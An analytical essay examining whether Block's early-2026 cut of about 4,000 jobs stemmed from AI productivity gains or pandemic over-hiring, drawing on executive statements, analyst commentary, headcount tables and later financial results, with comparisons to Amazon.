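Ahuja gave investors one measurement, saying that the amount of production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September. Production code runs in the products customers use, so the figure excludes experiments and abandoned drafts. Estrada's article misreported the increase as a rise in engineers' use of AI tools, which would be much less impressive. Ahuja did not explain whether Block was counting lines, changes or something else. Any of these can rise without customers getting more, and Jones's experience in 2025 is a good reason for caution.

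Jones put the number of engineers at 3,500. Even if 40% more code meant 40% more useful work, 2,500 engineers could do what 3,500 did before, so Block could dismiss 1,000 without losing output. It dismissed over 4,000 people. If AI had doubled every engineer's output, the same reasoning would justify 1,750 job cuts, less than half the total. At least 500 of those dismissed cannot have been engineers, since Block had only 3,500.

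This calculation is rough. Engineers were already reporting savings of eight to ten hours a week in the autumn, so some of the gain may have come before Ahuja's starting point in September. AI had also taken over work outside engineering. Jennings said in an April podcast, The a16z Show's *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026), that automated chat and telephone systems were handling most customer support inquiries. Still, the one figure Block published on the day accounts for perhaps a quarter of the cut.

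The other evidence was anecdotal. Ahuja told investors that small teams had finished engineering work in a fraction of the weeks it would once have taken. She told Estrada that a model for judging the risk of lending to a customer used to take a full quarter to build, but that a team using the new tools had built one much faster. This had persuaded managers that small teams could take on "really meaningful bodies of work". The model is a good example because it was a substantial project in an important part of the business. But Ahuja did not say how long it took with AI or how many people worked on it, and one success does not show how often such projects succeed.

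Jennings claimed much larger gains, saying that one or two engineers using AI could be 10, 20 or even 100 times more productive. If that were true of the average engineer, Ahuja's figure would have been at least 900%, not 40%, but Jennings may have been describing the best engineers on the most suitable tasks. He also said that a squad of three "might" build a feature that once had a team of 14. In the programme's introduction, this became a statement that teams of 14 now run with three. Even if Block does staff projects this way, that does not show that three people get as much done as 14 did.

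When Estrada raised the suspicion that Block was citing AI for cuts that were really due to ordinary over-hiring, Ahuja told sceptics to look at gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the staff grew to around 13,000. It then rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026. Block could approach the 2026 figure simply by employing fewer people, and the ratio does not show whether AI caused the earlier rise.

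Dorsey suggested in his letter that Block's strong results were "just beginning to reflect" faster product development. Judging by Block's accounts, the growth came mainly from lending. Gross profit in the fourth quarter of 2025 was $561 million higher than a year earlier, and 68% of the increase ($384 million) came from the category that includes Block's consumer loans. Cash App's lending through Borrow, its short-term loan service, had more than tripled. AI may have helped Block build and price these loans, but the company also lent to many more first-time borrowers, which could have raised gross profit without any improvement in how engineers worked.

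### How Block chose the number

Dorsey described the calculation in April. He and his executives first asked whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting again with the new tools, and all of them said no. They then asked how few people could keep Block's services running without interruption, how few could satisfy its regulators, and how many more it would need to grow, rebuild itself around AI and keep its financial promises to investors. The answer was roughly 6,000, with some spare people in case they had miscalculated. Ahuja said that managers had built their plans from the bottom up and that nobody had set a percentage to cut.

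By Dorsey's account, Block went from considering the cut to carrying it out in less than three weeks. This seems to conflict with Ahuja's remark that the cut "was not an overnight decision", but both can be right, because Block had spent two years building and adopting the tools before it took a few weeks to decide what they meant for its staff.

The exercise doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because almost any company that asks how few people it could run with will arrive at a number below its current headcount. Some employees will be working on projects that managers no longer want, and others will be there because the company hired too freely, as Dorsey admitted Block had done during the pandemic. To measure AI's effect, the executives would have had to do the exercise twice, with and without the new tools, and there is no sign that they did. If the answer without the tools had been 8,000,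 for example, AI would explain about half of the cut.

Jennings said that the cuts had fallen most heavily on software development, where the tools had improved most, and hardly at all on outbound sales. He argued that Block would have cut its operational teams instead if it had only been trimming waste. The pattern of cuts is the best evidence in Block's favour because it matched what AI was good at, whereas the pattern of Amazon's layoffs did not. But it isn't conclusive, since a company that had hired too many engineers would also cut engineers. Block also made few cuts to its compliance staff, which Jennings said was to avoid risk "even if the tools are there", so managers were weighing the danger of mistakes as well as what AI could do.

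### Displacement and anticipation

Block's argument combines displacement with an anticipatory cut. Its claim that a smaller team could already do more is a claim of displacement, and the code figures, the risk model and the automated customer support are all relevant to it. Dorsey's case for a cut of more than 40% also depended on his premise that the tools would keep improving quickly. Jennings said that Block had designed its new organisation around how the tools were working "now and what we expect to happen in the coming months and quarters".

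Ahuja made the same distinction on the day of the announcement, though more quietly. She told investors that some of Block's automation projects were almost fully in place while others were "earlier in their maturity", and that the long-term effect would depend on careful implementation. If some of the automation was unfinished, some of the people who left on 26 February may have been doing work that software could not yet do. She admitted to Estrada that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term.

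The most speculative part of the plan concerned managers. Dorsey thinks companies have layers of management mainly to pass information up and down. Because Block's employees work remotely, nearly everything they do leaves a record, such as a message, a document or a recorded meeting. He wanted an AI system to draw on these records so that anyone could ask it, rather than a manager, what was happening in the company. He called the predictive part of the system "very much a research bet". In April he said that at most about five people stood between him and any employee, and he hoped to cut that to two or three within the year. Jassy also wanted fewer layers at Amazon, but unlike Dorsey he did not claim that AI would do the work of the removed managers.

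Block did not say that it was cutting jobs to pay for AI. Ahuja said lower costs would leave more to invest in the business, but Block also expected its adjusted operating income to rise by more than $1 billion, so it evidently did not plan to spend all the savings. If Dorsey's account is true, AI was the actual reason for the cuts, except for any jobs that Block would have cut anyway.

### The engineer who joined to work on Goose

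Block also laid off people whose job was to promote the use of AI. One was Debbie O'Brien, an engineer in Mallorca whom Block had hired weeks earlier to work on Goose and help developers adopt AI agents (Estrada, 2026, *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*). Microsoft had previously laid her off. She said her team was shipping automations rapidly, including a tool that could produce release notes and videos in minutes.

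O'Brien was in a training session on 26 February when a manager ended the call and told everyone to check their email. Colleagues began to post that they had lost their jobs, but she had received only Dorsey's general note. At about half past midnight she reopened her computer and found termination papers to sign. Dorsey had promised everybody would hear that day and said he wanted the process to feel "awkward and human" rather than efficient and cold.

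AI is unlikely to have learned in a few weeks to do what Block had just hired O'Brien to do, although the headline on Estrada's article attributes the loss of her job to it. She described the layoffs as a "light switch" decision about risk and survival. A more natural explanation is that Block wanted fewer people in her kind of role once it had decided to shrink. Her case fits Dorsey's account of the timing. A company planning for months to dismiss 40% of its staff would probably have stopped hiring engineers, unless very few people knew of the plan, and Dorsey said that he had kept the group small.

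Jones, who was more senior, had a similar experience. She said she had been proud of her work the day before the announcement, and afterwards wondered whether teaching colleagues to use AI had led to their dismissal. She knew the tools well, so the fact that she took the possibility seriously is some evidence for it. But she raised it only as a question and, as far as her talk shows, had no part in choosing who would go.

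### What outsiders could check

Investors could verify from Block's published accounts that it was profitable and growing, and anyone with some technical skill could download Goose and try it. Estrada's interview and the later podcasts added detail, but almost all of it came from the people who had made the decision or helped carry it out.

Block quantified its job cuts but did not estimate how many people it would have needed without AI. It therefore had not quantified AI's possible effect on employment, although American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* called it an early company to do so. Block did not publish the data behind the 40% figure. It also published no breakdown of the lost jobs by type of work, so outsiders could not compare them with what the tools did well.

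Some of Block's claims could be tested later. If its services kept running and it met its forecasts, Dorsey would be right that 6,000 people were enough. But 6,000 people might also have been enough without AI, if Block had been employing thousands of people it did not need.

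## How analysts judged the explanations in March 2026

Outsiders began disputing Dorsey's explanation within a day, and the argument continued through March. Constantz and Mason (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing*, described a debate over whether AI was driving the cuts or was a pretext for ordinary cost-cutting at a company that had over-expanded. Nearly all of the commentary was about Block. Amazon, which had announced its second round of cuts a month earlier, came up mainly as a comparison.

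Two of the sceptics cited a remark by Altman. Malik (2026), in *Block & Tackle*, treated it as a judgment on explanations like Dorsey's, although Altman had made it a week before Block's announcement. Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’* used it more carefully, as a warning about some companies, and acknowledged that Dorsey might be an exception. Most of the other sceptics based their doubts on Block's history.

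The commentators disagreed about whether Block would have cut the jobs without AI, and about whether the AI tools of early 2026 could do the work. These are separate questions, because managers can cut jobs because of AI that turns out to be unable to do the work, and a company with capable AI tools might have cut jobs without them.

### Would the jobs have gone without AI?

The sceptics' main evidence was how fast Block had grown. These year-end headcounts come from Bullfincher, a website that collects company data, and the last one matches Block's annual report.

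| Year | Employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | |
| 2020 | 5,477 | +1,642 |
| 2021 | 8,521 | +3,044 |
| 2022 | 12,428 | +3,907 |
| 2023 | 12,985 | +557 |
| 2024 | 11,372 | −1,613 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | −1,167 |

Zachary Gunn, an analyst at Financial Technology Partners, thought Block's job cuts had more to do with the business "being bloated for so long" than with AI, according to Small's *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation’* (2026). Dan Dolev of the investment bank Mizuho said AI was probably not the cause of "the vast majority" of the cuts. Tangermann's *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real Story About Block’s AI Layoffs* quotes him and Jason Karsh, a former Block employee, who called the layoffs "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume". None of the three estimated in their published remarks how many people Block needed.

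Block's fast growth does not prove that it over-hired. Some of the 2022 increase in staff came from buying Afterpay that January. If Ahuja was right that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in both 2019 and 2023, while the staff more than tripled, gross profit must have grown about as fast as the staff. The critics could reply that a payments company should need fewer people per dollar of gross profit as it grows, since software that handles a million payments can handle ten million with few extra staff. If so, the flat ratio is itself a sign of over-hiring.

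Block had also started shrinking well before Dorsey gave AI as a reason. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* reports that the company set a limit of 12,000 employees in November 2023. It got below that limit by managing performance, merging duplicate teams and dropping some of its work. Over 2024 and 2025, its headcount fell by 2,780, or 21%.

That is an average of 1,390 a year, and at that pace Block would have needed about three years to shrink from 10,205 employees to 6,000. Over-hiring therefore better explains why Block was shrinking than why it cut 4,000 jobs at once. Managers sometimes put off a painful cut and then make it all at once, but something still has to prompt them.

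Hours after the announcement, Dorsey admitted on X that Block had "over-hired during COVID" because he had built separate company structures for Square and Cash App. Malik said Dorsey was confessing to a structural mistake while presenting the repair as an AI transformation. But Dorsey also said that Block had corrected the double structure in mid-2024, and that the over-hiring explanation left out much of the complexity, such as the company's expansion into lending, banking and instalment payments. Estrada reported the last point as a defence, while The Decoder took it as an admission of further bloat.

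Duplicated teams could explain Block's February 2026 cut only if the company had not finished the correction by mid-2024, and there are reasons to doubt that it had. Putting two divisions under one set of managers doesn't remove duplicate legal or design teams below them, and Block still had 11,372 employees at the end of 2024. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, wrote in February that the company was still trying to integrate Cash App with Square, though they may have meant the products rather than the teams.

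In a New York Times essay, *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren't What They Seem*, Aaron Zamost blamed turf wars between executives for duplicate teams "all over the organization". He said Block had made its layoffs of 2024, 2025 and early February 2026 to deal with the results. Zamost was head of communications at Square from 2015 to 2020, so he knew Dorsey and the company well, but he left before most of the hiring.

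Ahuja denied the charge, telling Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat," and citing the rise in gross profit per employee as evidence. Estrada (2026) repeated the argument on 21 March in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’* but cautioned that market conditions, new products and cost management also affect the figure.

The timing also fits Ahuja's argument poorly. By her own figures, gross profit per employee had risen by half, to $750,000, in 2024, but Block's staff began using Goose only around September of that year. The earlier layoffs explain part of the increase. Block's gross profit in 2025 was $10.36 billion, or about $1 million for each of its 10,205 employees. With the 12,985 employees it had in 2023, the figure would have been about $800,000 each.

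The same is true, to a greater degree, of Block's 2026 target of $2 million in gross profit per employee. If Block had kept all its staff and still met its forecast, the figure would have been about $1.2 million. The other $800,000 comes from dividing by fewer employees.

### What the comparison with rivals shows

Malik compared the 2025 results of Block and two other payments companies, PayPal and Adyen, and concluded that Block was by far the least efficient of the three. Dorsey had told Wired that Block was "already ahead of all of our peers" on cost and revenue per employee, Gizmodo reported. Gross profit per employee, which can be calculated from Malik's figures in the first two columns below, lends Dorsey some support.

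| Company | Operating income per employee | Share of gross profit kept as operating income | Implied gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | $167,000 | 16% | about $1,000,000 |
| PayPal | $269,000 | 41% | about $660,000 |
| Adyen | $281,000 | 53% | about $530,000 |

Block made more gross profit per employee than either rival and then spent much more of it. Its operating expenses came to about $8.65 billion, or nearly $850,000 per employee. That is far more than the average employee can have been paid, so much of the money must have gone to other things. Block's sales and marketing expenses, for example, include the cost of issuing cards and the losses on some of Cash App's free payments. The comparison is good evidence that Block was expensive to run, but much weaker evidence that it had too many employees.

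Josh Bersin, an analyst who advises companies on human resources, made a similar comparison in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026). He found that Block had less than half the gross margin of Visa, Mastercard and Shopify, and suspected that the cut was really a push for efficiency. He acknowledged that these were different businesses. Gross margin is also an odd measure here, since it depends on the direct cost of what a company sells and mostly leaves out the pay of engineers and office staff.

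Omar Garriott, who runs an institute for entrepreneurship at the University of Virginia's business school, rejected the idea that technology companies had too many people. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Is AI the Strategy—or the Scapegoat—Behind Block’s 40% Layoff?*, that he had worked for five big technology companies and none had felt bloated. He took Dorsey "at his word that this was about AI, and nothing more", although Dorsey himself had already conceded some overstaffing. Garriott did not claim inside knowledge of Block, and employees can feel overworked in a company that has assigned many of them to the wrong projects.

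Unlike the other commentators, Garriott also suggested that if the cut was not about AI, Block might have been seeing fewer transactions, which would be a bad sign for consumer spending. Block's results give this little support, since gross profit was growing by 24% and the company had just raised its forecast.

### The performance reviews of early February

On 7 February, before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason reported that Block was telling hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews, and that up to 10% of the workforce was at risk. Their report is the best clue to what Block would have done without AI.

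Block went from 10,205 employees to just under 6,000, a loss of about 4,200. If Block would have dismissed 10 per cent of its employees, or about 1,000 people, regardless of AI, then AI could account for at most the remaining departures, which number a little over 3,000, or about three-quarters of the cut.

The estimate depends on doubtful assumptions. The figure of "up to 10%" came from anonymous sources and could mean that Block planned to dismiss only 500 people. Companies often replace people they dismiss for poor performance. If Block had planned to replace them, its headcount would hardly have fallen, and nearly all of the 4,200 would need another explanation.

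It is also unclear whether the two sets of cuts overlap. Gizmodo treated the February dismissals as a separate, earlier round that had already cut 10% of Block's staff. If so, the 4,000 cuts do not include them. But if 1,000 people had already left, Block would have had only about 9,200 employees on 26 February and would have needed to cut only about 3,200 to reach 6,000. Dorsey said Block had more than 10,000 employees before the cuts, which suggests that most of those at risk had not yet left or that he was still counting them.

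The reviews may also have been connected with AI. Dorsey told staff that month that a "sizable portion" of them had been "phoning it in", which Malik reasonably said was not an AI story. Gizmodo added that Block seemed not to have mentioned AI as a reason for those dismissals, even though it already had the tools that Dorsey credited for the later cut. By Dorsey's account, however, he and his executives had agreed after the December holidays that the company should be smaller. Tougher reviews may have been an early result of that decision, or they may have been routine. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) described a series of job eliminations often tied to annual performance.

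Finally, the managers might have planned more cuts for later in the year. If Block had continued to shrink at its average pace for 2024 and 2025, it would have lost about 1,400 people by December, leaving 2,800 job cuts to explain. That figure is close to the first answer, though the reviews may just have been Block's way of keeping up that pace.

AI accounts for at most roughly 3,000 of Block's job cuts, though this estimate could be well off. The increase in code per engineer that Ahuja reported would justify about 1,000 of them. The other 2,000 must have come from gains Block did not publish, gains it expected later, or over-hiring that the reviews had not dealt with.

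### Could the tools of early 2026 do the work?

If all 10,205 employees had been fully occupied, the remaining 6,000 would each have had to do 70% more to complete the same work. If 1,000 of the original employees had been surplus, the increase would still have been over 50%. Malik put the required increase at 160%, but this seems to be the forecast rise in adjusted operating income per employee, which measures profit rather than work.

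Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies how people use AI, doubted even the lower figure. In a comment reproduced in Context Studios' *AI-Native Layoffs*, he found it "hard to imagine a firm-wide sudden 50% efficiency gain" because effective tools were very new and companies had little idea how to organise work around them. His point was mostly about organisation. A programmer may finish a week's work in a day, but the company gains little if the change then waits a week for approval. Jones had run into this problem at Block, where engineers wrote code faster than colleagues could review it.

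Those who believed Block's explanation cited the winter's improvement in coding models, as Dorsey had. Anton Korinek, an economist who works on the effects of advanced AI, gave them some independent support. In *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026), he said that the effects on jobs had been "quite ambiguous" in 2025 but that AI had advanced rapidly in the past few months. He said Block might be the start of a trend because competition could push other companies to follow. This was a cautious forecast about white-collar jobs in general, not an endorsement of the claim that Block's tools could replace 4,000 people. Competitors might copy the cut even if Block had made it too early.

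The investor Tomasz Tunguz was more confident. *The Game on the Field Has Changed* (Tunguz, 2026) argued that managers now expected twice the productivity from their staff, and mentioned a 67% jump in revenue per employee. But a company that dismisses 40% of its staff automatically raises its revenue per employee by 67% if revenue holds steady, because the same money is divided among 60 people instead of 100. His other example was Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and had annual revenue of $3.3 million per employee. Cursor, however, did not have to run a large regulated payments business while replacing the way it worked.

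Garriott, who thought the cut was entirely about AI, said the cost of building software was falling very fast, so a small team could launch a feature, hear from customers and change it within minutes. But he conceded that company-wide uses of AI were "still not super dialed in".

Bersin's doubts came from watching other employers. Of the more than 70 companies he had studied, those that used AI to make individual employees more productive mostly found that they could not cut many jobs. Larger savings required redesigning the work first. Block had started to do this with Jones's group of 50 engineers, but Bersin noted that none of the seven Block employees Business Insider had interviewed was clear about how the company would make the change. Seven people are a tiny sample, and executives may have had plans that their staff did not know about, though the staff would have to carry them out.

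He also estimated that an AI system doing the job of a $35,000 call-centre agent costs $15,000 to $20,000 a year, so the employer saves only about half the salary. He thought AI could cost more than the engineer it replaced, but he based this partly on an analysis by Google's Gemini model.

LeadDev's *Block’s massive AI-driven layoff is a warning* (2026) quotes two more cautious observers. Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Wedbush Securities, said AI tools would not "rip and replace" companies' existing software and were only as useful as the data they could reach. This objection applies less to Block than to most companies, since Goose could already search Block's databases and documents. Stefan Stern, a visiting professor at Bayes Business School in London, accepted that a company that reinvented its processes might need far fewer people, but thought wise managers would hesitate before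 "crudely wielding the axe".

#### Policy, support and compliance

Zamost had heard from former colleagues that Block was shrinking its policy team and eliminating diversity and inclusion roles, which looked to him like ordinary cost management. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Jack Dorsey's Block Accused of 'AI-Washing'*, he wrote that a chatbot can't meet a mayor or negotiate with the securities regulator.

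AI can eliminate jobs that it cannot do. If Block needs 1,000 fewer engineers because of AI, it also needs fewer recruiters and payroll staff. But that reasoning works poorly for a policy team, because its workload depends on governments and not on how many engineers Block employs. Zamost's examples are therefore good evidence that Block cut some jobs for other reasons. He gave no numbers, though, and policy and diversity teams are usually small, so they probably account for few of the 4,000 departures.

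Compliance was a more serious worry because Block moves other people's money. In its annual report, the company warned investors that it might rely more on AI for some legal, compliance and risk work, and that this could lead to investigations or penalties if the tools did not perform. It also said that whether it could operate with fewer staff would depend in part on how well its AI tools worked. Although lawyers put many remote risks into such reports, the second warning fits Dorsey's explanation better than the over-hiring one, because a company that dismisses only surplus staff doesn't need AI to do their work.

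People also disagreed about customer support. Gizmodo argued that if Block let customers use AI to create their own products, as Dorsey hoped, it would need plenty of support staff to handle the resulting errors and security problems. Block had not yet built these products, so this was speculation.

If automated systems were handling most support inquiries by April, as Jennings said, the doubters underestimated what AI could do in support. They were right that Block still needed people in compliance, since its managers made few cuts there. Coding agents have improved a great deal since March, so the believers were right about where the technology was heading. But this doesn't show that the tools Block had in February could already do the work of the people it dismissed, and Dorsey has since admitted that some of the cuts were mistakes.

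#### Two employees who worked with data

Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst, had no doubt that AI was involved. In News Controller's *I'm a data analyst who survived 3 rounds of layoffs at Block* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider essay, he recalls seeing AI automate his work and suspecting that cuts were coming. He was not a low performer, and he had survived three earlier rounds. His account is direct evidence of displacement in one job. But he had been at Block for nearly four years, so he joined in 2022, when it was hiring fastest, and over-hiring could also explain why Block cut his job.

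Block wanted to keep Naoko Takeda, a data scientist, and offered her a 75% pay rise, or 90% with a one-off bonus. She refused and left, writing that she had seen the company "discard half of my peers and double my pay". Gizmodo suggested that if her colleagues had received similar offers, Block would save little on payroll.

Giving all 6,000 remaining employees the 75% raise Block offered Takeda would have cost as much as employing 10,500 people on the old salaries, which is more than Block had before the cut. Since Block was forecasting lower costs, her offer cannot have been typical. One Slashdot reader claimed that most of the remaining staff had received such raises, but another could find no case except Takeda's. Block did tell investors that it expected to raise pay for some of the people it wanted to keep.

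Her offer suggests that Block did not think AI could replace her, although her job was closely related to the one Ureña-Valdes lost. The offer would make equal sense if AI had taken over routine analysis and made the people who could direct and check it more valuable, or if Block had cut too deeply and feared losing its remaining specialists.

### Why a company might prefer to name AI

A company can gain more from layoffs by attributing them to AI than by admitting it overhired. Suppose two companies each dismiss 1,000 people and save $200 million a year. One says it hired too many people during the pandemic. Investors add the $200 million to their forecasts, expect no further savings, and wonder what else the managers got wrong. The other says AI has made its employees more productive. Investors may expect more savings next year as the technology improves, and the managers seem to have foresight.

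Zamost thought that technology companies were under "immense pressure" to prove their AI credentials. He wrote that whether a company knew how to use AI mattered less than whether investors believed it was on the way to doing so. Block had particular reason to feel this pressure because its shares had fallen 40% since early 2025, according to Small, and 72% over five years, according to Malik.

Citing AI as the reason for job cuts can also spare a chief executive from admitting a mistake. Malik called this "narrative substitution", in which a management failure is presented as a technological transformation. Kowitt (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's Mass Job Cuts Expose Tech's Bogus Narrative*, placed Block in a long Silicon Valley tradition of describing business problems as bold visions, though she acknowledged that AI was a factor in the layoffs. Dorsey had run Block throughout the hiring boom,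 so any admission of over-hiring would reflect on him.

Malik's most striking example of poor discipline was a company-wide party in September 2025, with performances by Jay-Z and others, that cost $68.1 million. That was less than 1% of Block's operating expenses for the year, and it doesn't show how many engineers the company needed, though it looks bad five months before a layoff of 4,000 people.

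A motive for naming AI is weak evidence that the explanation is false, because a company that had become more productive through AI would also want to say so. Dorsey also admitted the over-hiring within hours, when people challenged him on X, which someone determined to hide it would not do. Blaming AI also has drawbacks for a company. Zamost described employees filling the screen with thumbs-down symbols during a video meeting that day, and The Decoder described putting AI first as careless when people were already anxious about their jobs. Block warned investors that customers' concerns about AI might hurt its reputation.

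#### The rise in Block's shares

Investors liked the announcement as a whole. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $54.53 on 26 February, before the results came out, and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, a gain of about 26%. Angelo put the gain at nearly 18% by the middle of the next day. Other outlets gave figures between 15% and 25%, probably because they checked the price at different times.

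Investors had reasons to reward Block besides Dorsey's talk about AI. At almost the same time, they learned that the company's gross profit had grown by 24%, that it had raised its forecasts for 2026, and that it would soon have 4,000 fewer people to pay. Malik, who was skeptical of the AI explanation, thought the market was "rewarding the cut" and that nobody looked to Block for a vision of AI.

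The size of the rise is consistent with his view. The wider profit margin that Block forecast for 2026 added about 30% to its expected adjusted operating income. An investor who valued the company at a fixed multiple of that profit could have paid 30% more for the shares without having an opinion about AI. The investor only had to believe that 6,000 people could deliver the forecast, whether because the tools were good or because Block had been overstaffed.

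One could measure the value of the AI story only if Block published the same results, forecast and job cuts with a different explanation. Not every analyst was impressed by the announcement. Brett Horn of the research firm Morningstar kept his estimate of the shares' fair value at $83. Estrada quotes him as saying it was uncertain how cutting staff and "betting on AI productivity gains" would affect the company in the long term.

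### Amazon and the middle view

In a commentary that Kurtenbach quoted, Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management said that other large employers had announced tens of thousands of cuts and that some, unlike Block, had "downplayed the AI link." He didn't name those employers, but the description fits Amazon, since Jassy denied that AI was driving its October layoffs. If investors reward companies for citing AI, Jassy passed up that reward.

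Malik nevertheless listed Amazon with Google and Meta as companies that used AI as cover for their expansion during the pandemic. This is mostly unfair to Amazon, because the best evidence that it attributed the cuts to AI would be the one paragraph about AI in Galetti's October message. But Malik's underlying belief that Amazon would have made the cuts anyway is close to what Jassy himself said.

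Amazon's cuts are also easier to explain without AI because they were proportionally much smaller. Amazon cut 8.6% of its corporate staff in two rounds, while Block cut about 40% of its entire workforce in one. A large company can cut 8.6% of its office jobs in an ordinary reorganisation. A Slashdot reader summarised a video in which a former Amazon hiring manager said the company had hired far too many people during and after the pandemic, partly because managers with bigger teams had more power. This account is third-hand, but it could explain both the surplus staff and the layers that Jassy complained about.

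Coding agents improved over the winter, too late to have been the reason for Amazon's October cuts. If Galetti was right that the January cuts only completed work begun in the autumn, the better models were not the reason for those either. Angelo mentioned Amazon only for Jassy's forecast that AI would eventually reduce the company's headcount.

A middle view between the believers and the doubters is that both companies were cutting jobs in anticipation of efficiency gains from AI. Slashdot quotes Bloomberg on a survey of global executives, published in the Harvard Business Review, which found that the layoffs companies attributed to AI were "almost entirely anticipatory". The executives expected large efficiency gains that they had not yet seen.

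Dorsey told Wired that Block's cut was "proactive" and that AI tools were "presenting a future" in which companies would have a different structure. He also said he had looked closely at what the tools could do "now". Gizmodo complained that these seemed to be two different answers, but they are compatible if AI could already do some of the work and he expected it to do the rest soon. Ahuja later said she thought it "better to be a little bit early than to be too late", as quoted in Telugu Times' *Block CFO*. Zamost thought nobody knew whether AI was the real reason, "not even Block itself".

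The evidence that Amazon cut jobs in anticipation of AI is weaker. Managers may have had Jassy's forecast in mind when they chose which jobs to cut, but neither he nor Galetti said so. If the managers did, Amazon understated AI's role in its layoffs, which is the opposite of AI washing.

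## What happened at the two companies after the cuts

Dorsey had tied his explanation to financial forecasts, so investors could begin checking it within months. Block raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit from $12.2 billion in February to $12.63 billion by November, according to Shaju and Srivastava's Reuters report *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). Over the same months, it raised its forecast for adjusted operating income from $3.2 billion to $3.52 billion, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the company's third-quarter letter to shareholders.

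So far, roughly 6,000 people have been enough to run Block and keep it growing. This counts in Dorsey's favour, since a company that had dismissed thousands of people it needed might have been in trouble by the autumn. But it doesn't show that AI is what allowed Block to manage with fewer people.

### Where Block's profit came from

Block had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter because it recorded $852 million for the layoffs and expected legal costs. The layoffs alone had cost $495 million by the end of September, near the top of the range Block gave in February. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* puts the expected savings at $800 million to $900 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost of the layoffs in about seven months.

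In the third quarter, Block's gross profit was $3.24 billion, up 22% on a year earlier, and its adjusted operating income was $923 million, up 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App. In Block's own figures, the rise appears to be split more evenly between lending and other sources.

| Third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier | Effect on adjusted operating income |
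|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | about +$575 million |
| Higher losses on transactions and loans | about −$240 million |
| Lower spending on everything else | about +$105 million |
| Total | +$443 million |

The last item before the total understates what the layoffs saved. If Block was already saving at the full annual rate, the layoffs saved $200 million to $225 million in the quarter, and increases in other spending, such as marketing, must have offset about half of that. Without the layoff savings, adjusted operating income would have risen by about half instead of nearly doubling. Lending and job cuts therefore both contributed a great deal to the increase, and AI isn't needed to explain either.

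Cash App supplied more than three-quarters of the increase in gross profit. Consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion in the quarter. A lender can grow like this without adding many staff, as Block could before it had Goose, because software makes most of the decisions and a $400 loan takes no more work than a $200 one.

Block's losses on transactions and loans rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, faster than its lending grew. Ahuja told Reuters that repayment rates were strong. Block had said in May that its losses would grow more slowly as the year went on, and they did, after rising 195% in the first quarter. The losses still matter for judging the company's efficiency, because Block does not subtract them when it calculates gross profit. Subtracting them reduces the third-quarter increase in gross profit from 22% to about 15%.

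The timing of the growth doesn't point clearly to the smaller workforce either.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.29 billion | 9% |
| Q2 2025 | $2.54 billion | 14% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% |
| Q2 2026 (implied by the full-year forecast) | about $3.16 billion | about 25% |
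| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | $3.32 billion | about 15% |

Block's growth sped up for a year while the company had more than 10,000 employees, peaked in the quarter when it laid off 4,000 of them, and has slowed since. The slowdown is not evidence that the layoffs did harm, because each quarter of 2026 is being compared with a stronger quarter of 2025, and Block chose to give up some income, for instance by lowering its fees on certain bitcoin trades. Dorsey said a smaller team with better tools could "do more", but growth has not yet sped up since the layoffs.

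Product development spending, a better indicator of what happened to the engineers, fell 11% to $636 million in the third quarter, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The article concluded that AI and automation were filling the gap left by the missing staff. Lower spending and higher gross profit don't establish this, because most of the extra gross profit came from loans.

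The 11% is surprisingly small, given that Block cut about 40% of its staff and Jennings had said that software development was the most affected. Higher software and cloud costs may be part of the explanation. Block told shareholders in May that these had offset some of the savings on staff in the first quarter. AI tools add to both kinds of cost, so Block may be spending on computing some of what it used to spend on salaries, which would fit Dorsey's account. Pay rises for the engineers who stayed would also have kept spending up. Block has not said how large either effect was.

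### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja had told sceptics to judge Block by its gross profit per employee, which would rise from about $1 million to about $2 million within a year under the company's February targets. This doubling can be calculated without any assumption about AI. Block forecast 18% growth in gross profit and cut about 41% of its staff, leaving about 59%, and 1.18 divided by 0.59 is 2.

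| Case | Gross profit | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $10.36 billion | 10,205 | $1.02 million |
| February forecast, no job cuts | $12.2 billion | 10,205 | $1.20 million |
| No growth, job cuts made | $10.36 billion | 6,000 | $1.73 million |
| February forecast, job cuts made | $12.2 billion | 6,000 | $2.03 million |
| November forecast, job cuts made | $12.63 billion | 6,000 | $2.11 million |

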